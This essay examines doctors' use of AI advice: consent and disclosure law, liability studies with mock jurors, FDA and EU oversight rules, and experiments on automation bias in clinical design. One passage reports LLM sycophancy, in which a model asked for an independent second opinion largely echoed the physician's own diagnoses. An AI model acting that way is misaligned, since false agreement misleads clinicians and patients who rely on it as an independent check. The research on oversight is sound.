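Cohen argues that US law probably does not require doctors to tell patients that they used an AI system. Some states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and others what a reasonable patient would find important, but he expects the same result under both standards. A doctor who recommends surgery may be drawing on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the last 30 patients she saw. Nobody expects her to list these influences, and an AI system can be seen as another one. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke describes the case law as limited and agrees that current doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI use in most cases.

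US courts have found that doctors can breach the duty of informed consent by letting another surgeon operate in place of the one the patient chose, or by letting a non-doctor perform part of an operation. Cohen suggests that a patient could make a similar complaint about a doctor's use of an AI system, and that the complaint gets stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts the system's recommendation. He is not sure a court would accept the comparison, because the earlier cases concerned who performed the surgery, not who recommended it.

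Cohen also thinks a claim would be more plausible if the doctor falsely denied using AI when asked, if the hospital had bought the system to save money, or if nobody could explain how the system worked. He sees arguments on both sides of the last point. A patient would surely want to know that a doctor had consulted a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. But Cohen, like London, also compares opaque systems with drugs that doctors recommend without knowing how they work. By this reasoning, a doctor would have to disclose her use of an AI system only if nobody had shown it to be reliable. Cohen asks why the law should not require proof of reliability instead.

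The leading UK case on consent is *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk. She had a policy of withholding it because she believed that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean section, and that this would not be in their interests. The baby was seriously harmed, and the Supreme Court concluded that a caesarean would have prevented the harm.

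The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The judges added that the test "cannot be reduced to percentages", and that doctors do not fulfil their duty by overwhelming patients with technical details or routinely demanding a signature.

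This test covers the risks of a treatment and the alternatives to it, but not how the doctor arrived at her advice. A patient who has told his doctor that he distrusts computers might argue that she should have known he would care that she relied on AI. A court could agree only by counting that reliance as a risk of the treatment, which would stretch the test.

The duty to mention alternatives applies more directly. If software recommends only a mastectomy for a woman who could reasonably choose a lumpectomy, the surgeon still has to mention the lumpectomy. But the UK Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that doctors may use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgement. If a whole specialty came to treat the software's list of options as complete, its doctors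 might no longer have a legal duty to mention anything else.

### Should doctors tell patients anyway?

Stanford University's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites recent surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified about its use. Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) rejects the comparison between using AI and consulting a journal article, and argues that patients should know if their clinician collaborated with an AI model. The distinction has some merit, because an article describes patients in general and leaves the doctor to work out how it applies to a particular patient, while an AI system may do that part too. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article,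 argues that it is unjust not to tell people of colour that a technology involved in their care probably encodes centuries of unequal treatment.

Hatherley (2025) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that clinicians have no such obligation. He says that if a tool is risky enough to need a warning, the hospital should fix it, limit its role or stop using it, instead of asking patients to accept the risk. He also sees a double standard in requiring doctors to warn patients about biased software but not about their own biases.

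He also doesn't think patients' reactions can settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their decisions if they learned their doctor was gay, but that would not oblige the doctor to tell them. The example shows that a patient's preference alone is not enough to require disclosure. But unlike a doctor's sexuality, the source of her advice bears on whether it is sound.

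Hatherley adds that no evidence shows that people who distrust algorithms also distrust clinicians who use them. The survey finding that 60% of people would be uncomfortable comes close to such evidence, but saying so does not mean they would refuse an operation.

Hatherley's reply to the argument from autonomy depends most on what clinicians actually do. He accepts that software can contain values the patient does not share, but considers the threat negligible if the clinician knows what those values are, uses the software only as an aid and discusses the options responsibly. A clinician who defers to the software does none of this reliably. Hatherley would answer that her mistake is giving the software too large a role, which disclosure doesn't correct. Admitting where a recommendation came from doesn't help her explain it. That is true, but a patient who knows that software ranked the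 treatments can ask what criteria it used or get a second opinion. Without disclosure, the patient has to rely on the clinician to notice the problem.

He is more persuasive on how institutions could misuse disclosure. A hospital could mention AI on every consent form and then claim that patients had accepted its faults, even though telling patients about a bad tool does not improve it. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) similarly argues for separating respect for a patient's autonomy from the duties to do good and to be fair.

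A rule could avoid some of this by covering only AI that affects the choice. Di Palma and colleagues suggest that AI's influence is material when clinicians use its output as a reason to select, exclude or prioritise an option, or to decide how urgent care is. The 12% risk score would qualify if the doctor gave it as her reason for suggesting a statin, but a spelling aid would not. But the crossover study of misleading AI output suggested that clinicians may not notice when an output has influenced them. It would be easier to ask whether the clinician saw the output before making her recommendation, because a computer log could confirm it.

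### Refusing the AI, or contesting its answer

Some patients who learn about the AI may want their doctor to work without it. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of this right, which covers only work AI does entirely by itself, from a strong version, which covers any use of AI. Only the strong version would help the prostate patient, whose doctor made the final recommendation.

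Ploug and Holm base the strong version on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A concern is rational if the patient can give a consistent account of how society might end up in an undesirable state, and the account fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. Patients might worry, for example, that AI will outmatch physicians, that a monopoly will control AI diagnosis, or that AI will take over important institutions. A patient who objects to where the technology is leading could therefore refuse an accurate system that would probably benefit him.

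Hatherley considers this far too broad. Patients have also had rational concerns about managed care, the US practice of containing costs by controlling which services patients receive, but they have no general right to refuse it. He adds that if manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray, MRI and electrocardiogram machines, hospitals would have to maintain a second set of equipment for patients who refuse AI. Ploug and Holm suggest that these patients could instead ask for less use of AI, but Hatherley thinks this suggestion severely weakens their reasoning.

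The cost of duplicate equipment is a good objection to a right to refuse AI when the AI is part of a scanner, but a weak one when it only gives advice. A doctor can discuss prostate surgery without opening a program that recommends it. But the patient would have to refuse before the doctor opens the program, because the doctor can't forget a recommendation she has already seen. A right to refuse AI advice therefore requires telling patients about the AI before it is used. Patients should also know that a doctor working without it may give a less accurate estimate.

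In another 2020 paper, Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. To do so effectively, a patient needs to know what data the system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the system and the health professionals divided the work. They consider this less demanding than some explainability requirements, because a patient can dispute a wrong entry in the record without understanding the network that processed it.

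This would have helped Kathryn, the student with the high opioid score, but information alone would not have let her clear her record. A right to contest puts work on people who may be too ill to do it, and those with education, time and a persistent relative would probably benefit most. Hospitals could reduce this unfairness by giving someone else the job of pursuing the challenge and the authority to change the result.

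### Disclosure laws in force

Some legislators have acted without waiting for courts to extend the law of consent. The rules in the table would affect the man with prostate cancer in very different ways.

| Law | In force since | When it applies | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: Law 132 of 2025 | 10 October 2025 | Clinicians use AI in the patient's care | That they are using AI |
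| Texas: Senate Bill 1188 | 1 September 2025 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record | That the practitioner is using AI |
| California: Assembly Bill 3030 | 1 January 2025 | A health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message to a patient about clinical information | That AI generated the message, and how to contact a human |

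In Texas and Italy, his doctor would have to tell him about the AI. The California law would not require this, because the system advised her and did not write to him. It also exempts any message that a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed. The exemption is reasonable if she corrects the draft carefully, but a tired doctor who skims it before sending it would probably claim it too. The Texas law also requires practitioners to review records that they create with AI. Neither state's law requires the doctor to explain how the AI affected her recommendation.

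Italy's law is broader. According to Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025), clinicians may use AI for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, but doctors always make the final decision. Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Article 7 requires performance to be measured continuously to reduce errors, and describes a ban on using AI to select or condition access to healthcare. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Italy enacts Law No. 132/2025 on artificial intelligence* describes the ban more narrowly, as a ban on discrimination in access.

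Di Palma and colleagues argue that the law should be read together with Law 219 of 2017, Italy's law on consent, and that the two support informing patients with a meaningful explanation instead of a generic notice, such as a line on a form. According to pharmaphorum's *What US healthcare companies and medical researchers need to know*, the law requires decrees and guidance by October 2026, which may add further details. The rule that doctors make the final decision establishes who is responsible, but not how carefully they must examine the AI's advice.

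### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Doctors who use AI might be sued if they harm a patient by following wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. Legal scholars had warned mainly about following wrong advice. US malpractice law compares doctors' decisions with accepted practice, so following an AI system's unusual recommendation looked risky.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how laypeople judge physicians who accept or reject AI advice, using a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the physician's decision harmed the patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice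 than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they did not judge physicians less harshly for rejecting the advice and providing standard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the US evidence that jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations, the opposite of what many had feared.

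Radiologists face a similar pressure. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Participants considered the radiologists more culpable if an AI system had found the abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). They were less likely to hold a radiologist liable if the AI had missed it too, and learning the AI's error rates also reduced perceived liability (Penn State, *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*).

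Error rates matter because jurors in a lawsuit see only one case. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans for bleeding and 90 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 89 of them and wrongly dismisses one real bleed was right in 89 of the 90 cases where she overruled the AI. The jury sees only the missed bleed and the AI's warning about it. Unless someone explains how often the system gives false alarms, dismissing that warning looks careless.

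A 2026 follow-up suggests that the way a radiologist uses AI also affects blame. In the scenario, AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The patient was no better off in the second version, so the jurors were presumably giving credit for effort. A hospital could respond by giving radiologists time for a careful second review, or by only requiring them to record that they did one.

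These experiments suggest that jurors usually punish doctors more for disagreeing with AI than for agreeing with it, which gives a doctor who fears being sued a reason to defer. But reading a short scenario is very different from sitting through a trial with lawyers and opposing experts. AJMC (2026) notes that the follow-up cannot predict real outcomes, and that nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

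The most useful experiment on shared decisions would present jurors with a doctor who departs from the AI's advice because the patient, after a proper explanation, wanted something else. If jurors blamed her as much as a doctor who carelessly ignored the AI, respecting patients' preferences would carry a legal risk. If they blamed her less, hospitals could reassure doctors that a good conversation with the patient, properly recorded, offers some protection.

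### Responsibility without the means to review

Regulators, vendors and hospitals often respond to worries about AI by saying a human remains "in the loop". Critics say this person may be there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Responsibility for a failure falls on the nearest person, even if they had little control over the system.

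This could happen in medicine when doctors lack the time to review AI outputs. If a doctor receives 60 outputs in a shift and each takes two minutes to review properly, she needs two hours. If her schedule allows 20 minutes, she can review ten and must accept or reject the other 50 largely unexamined, even though her name is on all 60. Di Palma and colleagues point out that a clinician cannot meaningfully oversee a system if her organisation gives her neither the information nor the time to inspect its output. The organisation also chooses the system, configures it, trains the staff and monitors the results.

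Clinicians should still bear some responsibility. The doctor is often the only person who can see that the advice doesn't suit the patient, and she may have less reason to look if nobody will hold her responsible. The German transplant patients also wanted a doctor to make the final decision. But if a hospital made proper review impossible, it should share the blame for what the doctor missed, and so should a vendor that concealed a known fault. If only the doctor is responsible, the hospital and the vendor have less reason to fix the conditions that produced the error.

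### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

In the United States, some decision support avoids regulation as a medical device because Congress exempted it in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains which software qualifies. It has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
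2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The first criterion excludes software that reads mammograms or photographs of moles, which remains a medical device even if it explains its output well. The fourth is the most relevant to deference. FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating in plain language whom the software is for, what information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also give the clinician relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data.

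The FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can qualify if it shows the basis for the ranking, provides the full study reports and summarises the strength of each study. Software that ranks treatments for depression fails if the full reports are unavailable and it does not identify which studies best match the patient. Software that suggests what to do after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases, fails because doctors cannot see which information it considered, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which factors most influenced the advice.

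According to the FDA's guidance, automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission. The FDA believes this bias increases in an emergency because there is too little time to consider other information, so it treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth criterion. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device, and the FDA can oversee such products, whose advice clinicians have no time to review.

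Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only source for automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. One old article is thin support for the claim that urgency makes the bias worse, and the clinical evidence on time pressure is weak too. But even without that claim, the FDA can conclude that a doctor with 30 seconds can't study how an algorithm was tested. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) raises the more practical problem that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". Its examples give some indication. Software that estimates the future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, but software that predicts one within the next 24 hours cannot.

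The 2026 guidance is also more permissive about single recommendations. Cooley explains that software had to offer more than one option under the 2022 version. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

By that standard, a preference-sensitive decision should not qualify, because it involves more than one reasonable option. One of the FDA's examples makes this less certain. In it, the FDA would allow software to assign patients with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, based on their history, the duration of their symptoms and clinical findings. Some of these patients would do a lot to avoid an operation, while others are tired of exercises that haven't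 worked. This example doesn't list patients' preferences among the inputs, though another, a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, does. A clinician would have to ask about them, and she has little reason to when the software shows only one option.

The fourth criterion can require developers to make review possible, but it applies only to the product, so a doctor who never opens the supporting information does not breach it. Doctors who do open it may still be misled, since CORA's users often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

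### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act treats many medical AI systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

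Requiring awareness is a modest step, since planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the Pakistani trial even though they had been trained. The duties the Act gives hospitals are more promising. Like other organisations that use high-risk systems, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A doctor whose manager questions every override arguably lacks authority, and one given 20 minutes to do two hours of review arguably lacks support. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much support is enough.

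Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Most diagnostic software would come under the later date. Until then, Article 14 describes what good oversight should look like, but a patient cannot complain that a hospital has breached it.

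### What medical boards ask of doctors

Professional rules apply directly to doctors. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians, adopted guidance that holds physicians responsible for how they use AI. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be ready to give a rationale, and may fall short of the standard of care by implementing it without one, even if the patient does well. Signing off on the recommendation would not be enough, because "the software recommended it" would not count as a rationale.

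Under the guidance, a physician has more to do when she disagrees with the AI's recommendation than when she agrees. She should document why she disagreed and be ready to defend her decision if the patient does badly. Writing down a reason is sensible and may protect her in court, but on a busy day it also makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing. Medical boards could remove that difference by asking for the same short note in both cases, saying which facts about the patient and which of the patient's wishes support the decision.

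## Which designs keep the clinician's judgement at work?

Rules can require a doctor to review an AI system's advice, but how well she reviews it depends partly on when and how the software presents it. Researchers have tried changing whether the doctor or the AI answers first, slowing the doctor down, flagging doubtful answers, and replacing verdicts with critiques.

### Doctor first or AI first?

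Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases, the same ones Goh's group had used. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians first wrote their own answers using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted their answers in with the case, read the AI's opinion, and kept or revised what they had written. The software also compared the two opinions and briefly critiqued each diagnosis.

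| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%, its median (89.5%) rounded up. The AI's average, 87%, is the fairer comparison because the other scores are averages. Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did without it. The 3-point gap between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On what the researchers call clinically actionable decisions (the final diagnosis and the next steps), physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than the other group (1.1 to 16).

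The physicians may have done better simply because the AI was good. A physician who copied its answers would have scored about 87%, 12 points more than physicians scored without it, and copying is easier when the answer is already on the screen. We can't tell from the trial whether physicians used their judgement in accepting the AI's answers or just deferred to it, because nobody planted errors or counted the cases in which the physician had been right and the AI wrong.

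Among physicians who answered before reading the AI's opinion, the score for actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after they read it and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by one point out of four. The 75% baseline came from these physicians' own first answers, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case twice.

Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, though this difference could be due to chance. Among participants who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, which would add about half an hour to a day with 20 such cases.

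### A second opinion that has seen the first

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent, but in this trial the AI's often wasn't. The AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering what the physician had written. To check whether it did, Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group, all based on two of the six vignettes. When the AI had received a physician's three diagnoses, its own list contained all three in 48% of cases. When it had gone first, its list contained all three diagnoses that a physician had reached separately in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

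The sample is small, but a difference of roughly 14 cases to one is hard to attribute to chance. It fits the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, called sycophancy, which may come from training that rewards the answers people like. The doctor may then take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her own view. This would undermine the "rule of disagreement" that Kempt and Nagel discuss, under which a doctor needs a colleague's opinion only if the AI contradicts her, because an AI that repeated her mistaken diagnoses would never trigger that second opinion.

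Telling the model to ignore the physician's answer did not work reliably, but the software could withhold that answer. It could send the model only the case, store the reply, and then compare the reply with the physician's answer. Some participants did something like this by mistake when they pasted in the case without their answers. In a clinic, the AI still would not be fully independent, because the physician decides which findings go into the summary and may leave out those that don't fit the diagnosis she suspects.

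### When the first answer on the screen is wrong

A design can affect how often clinicians accept good advice (RAIR) and how often they resist bad advice (RSR). The table applies three invented pairs of these rates to the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases. In the version with the stronger AI, the AI is right in 90 cases and the clinician in 75; in the version with the weaker AI, the AI is right in 75 and the clinician in 90. In each version, both are right in 70 cases and both are wrong in 5.

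| Effect of the design | RAIR | RSR | Right answers with the stronger AI | Right answers with the weaker AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 85 | 85 |
| More distrust | 40% | 80% | 82 | 88 |
| Better discrimination | 70% | 80% | 88 | 89.5 |

Distrust improves results with the weaker AI but worsens them with the stronger one. Only getting better at telling right advice from wrong helps with both.

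Several experiments suggest that clinicians' RSR is higher when they answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Each saw 12 images, of which the AI diagnosed about 9.5 correctly. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestion first did worse than those who answered first. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, they deferred most when an LLM's explanation came with the suggestion. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists cited by Everett and colleagues, found a similar anchoring effect.

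However, Xu's physicians made few correct diagnoses that wrong AI advice could have changed. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. If they did about as well on the images that the AI got wrong, those who answered first made only around 20 correct diagnoses in total on those images. The paper's claim that experienced physicians are resilient to AI errors therefore needs testing on a task they can do reasonably well alone.

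An experiment outside medicine measured both sides of the trade-off more directly. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China classroom scenarios with six sound and six misleading recommendations. When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of a fully correct final answer compared with those who did not. When it was sound, their odds were 18% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 40% lower to 13% higher. Answering first clearly protected trainees from bad advice, but it is uncertain whether it also made them benefit less from good advice.

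These findings are compatible with Everett's. Seeing the AI's answer first should help clinicians when the AI is nearly always right, and giving their own answer first should help when it is often wrong. A hospital would need to know the AI's error rate on its own patients before choosing which order to use.

A third arrangement, in breast screening, replaces the first of two readers with an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists read scans from 220 women after a first reading by either an AI system or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. The radiologists showed little deference to the AI, perhaps because a second reader's job is to check. But the AI's first readings were less accurate than the radiologists', and the final decisions that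 followed them were less accurate too. At the cancer rate found in ordinary screening, 20.8% of women would have been recalled for further tests when the AI read first, compared with 16.8% when a radiologist did.

### Making clinicians stop and think

Requiring users to answer before they see advice is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes them think before they can accept a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Software can also impose a delay.

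The best-known test with AI is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that they compared three kinds of forcing with ordinary AI explanations and found that forcing reduced over-reliance more, but users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best. Hospital staff who find a step irritating may learn to click through it. For example, a doctor who has to type a diagnosis before seeing the AI's could enter the first thing that comes to mind.

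The clinical tests have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then reduced its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw its answer first.

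Answering first did not help. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who had answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Since there were only two possible answers, those who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answer in nearly half of the cases. The gap between the groups could be due to chance, since each had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, but it does not support the expected benefit of answering first.

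The participants' confidence may explain why. Among those who answered first, unaided accuracy stayed about the same, but confidence in those unaided answers fell, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted themselves instead of the system because they had heard it was 96% accurate. A doctor who answers first has something to compare with the AI's answer, but if she assumes that any conflict is her own mistake, the comparison will only make her less sure.

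*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites another failure, a study of 373 participants in which three forcing techniques did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Forcing worked particularly badly for participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that LLMs play in decisions, warns that forcing may sometimes increase automation bias or tire physicians with alerts.

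Clinicians who commit to an answer first can still reject good advice. The dermatologists in Küper's study answered first and then rejected most of the correct suggestions that contradicted them. Researchers who test forcing should therefore report how often clinicians accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because a drop in over-reliance could just mean that clinicians changed their answers less often.

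### Why explanations and citations do not reliably protect

Explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased model in Jabbour's experiment. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations written by an LLM made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses presented, even though the explanations contained important errors.

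Xu and colleagues measured this effect in 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI was right on ten of 12 images. With a bare prediction, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With an LLM's explanation, it rose by 13.4 points and fell by 21.1. The explanation therefore made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy still rose more with the explanation (7.7 points, compared with 4.8) because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, people would do worse with the explanation than with the bare prediction once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

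Whether an explanation protects people from over-relying on AI seems to depend on how much work it saves them. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites a survey by Fok and Weld, which similarly concluded that explanations seldom enable people and AI together to outperform either alone unless the explanations help people verify the answer.

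By this standard, a mark on a scan should protect a radiologist's judgement better than a paragraph of reasoning, because the mark is quicker to check. But doctors often gave up a right answer when a CORA citation seemed to support a wrong one, even though the citations looked easy to check.

Good explanations can still improve decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI predictions and 82.7% when the predictions came with explanations. But while 34 of them did better with the explanations, 20 did worse. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, found that more detailed explanations did not always improve the breast cancer diagnoses of 28 clinicians.

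### Traffic lights for doubtful answers

An explanation leaves the clinician to work out whether to believe it. Telling her which answers look doubtful is more direct. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the Pakistani trial of planted errors, tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and optional access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

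One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. A second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating was an average from three LLMs of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher than the first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most promising trial result for a simple remedy, but the average covers both sound and faulty recommendations. If the cues made no difference where the advice was sound, they must have raised scores by about 15 points where it was faulty. Alternatively, they could have raised scores by 20 points where the advice was faulty and lowered them by 5 where it was sound, which would mean they also led physicians to reject some good advice. Separate results for sound and faulty advice would show which happened.

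Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other LLMs to catch, because the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes the researchers inserted. When ChatGPT makes its own error, the cause may be a gap or a common misconception in medical texts that the other models also learned from. The light could then be green on a wrong answer, and the doctor would have even less reason to check. A further trial could use real errors and report how often the light was wrong.

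A physician who follows the light is still deferring, but to several models instead of one. That may be a good policy if the light is accurate. To keep using her own judgement, she would have to go back to the patient's results when the light is red, and not assume the output is correct when it is green.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A general warning takes almost no effort to add. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings with an invented disease. Participants diagnosed it by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. The AI's errors were always in the same direction. In the first experiment, 64 students were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 were told that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 were told nothing about its accuracy.

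The two figures mean the same thing, but emphasising the errors did more to stop students from following wrong advice. It also made them less likely to keep making the AI's characteristic mistake after they stopped using it. In a second experiment, a general message about possible errors and biases also reduced this carry-over. In a third, people with AI support made more errors than a group working without AI, even when the researchers had warned them.

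The warnings therefore raised something like RSR, but not enough to undo the harm. The experiments provide little evidence about RAIR, because people can do this task well by themselves and lose little by ignoring the AI, whereas a clinician who ignores the AI on a difficult scan could miss a cancer. Vicente and Matute cite earlier research by Kim and Song in which giving people any figure for an AI's performance, whether framed as accuracy or error, made them less willing to accept its recommendations. A warning that applies equally to every answer doesn't help the clinician decide which ones to reject.

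Hospitals could still change how they describe the software. Schlicker's participants heard that their AI was 96% accurate. Saying that it is wrong in one case out of 25 is equally true, and may make it easier for a doctor to believe that it is wrong about the patient in front of her.

### Critiques and competing options

Software can also comment on the clinician's plan instead of proposing one. Researchers built such critiquing systems in the early 1980s, and Everett and colleagues drew on two 1983 papers describing them. The clinician enters her plan, and the software points out risks or alternatives she may have missed. For example, it might flag a drug that the kidneys clear if the patient's kidney function is poor. She can usually check a specific objection like this more quickly than a complete rival plan, and the research on explanations suggests that she needs advice she can check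 quickly.

This approach requires the clinician to form a plan first and spend time entering it. It could also lead to errors of omission, since she may take the absence of criticism as approval. Sycophancy makes such errors more likely with an LLM. The overlap in Everett's trial suggests that a model given her plan may accept too much of it, so the software should obtain the model's assessment before giving it her plan.

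Everett's trial included critiques, but no group used the same system without them, so the trial can't show how much they contributed. In 10% of the second-opinion cases, the AI did not produce the joint analysis it was supposed to display. Critiques can also contain errors. One participant noticed that the AI had wrongly described a patient as having a fever when the patient's temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), which is below the usual cut-off.

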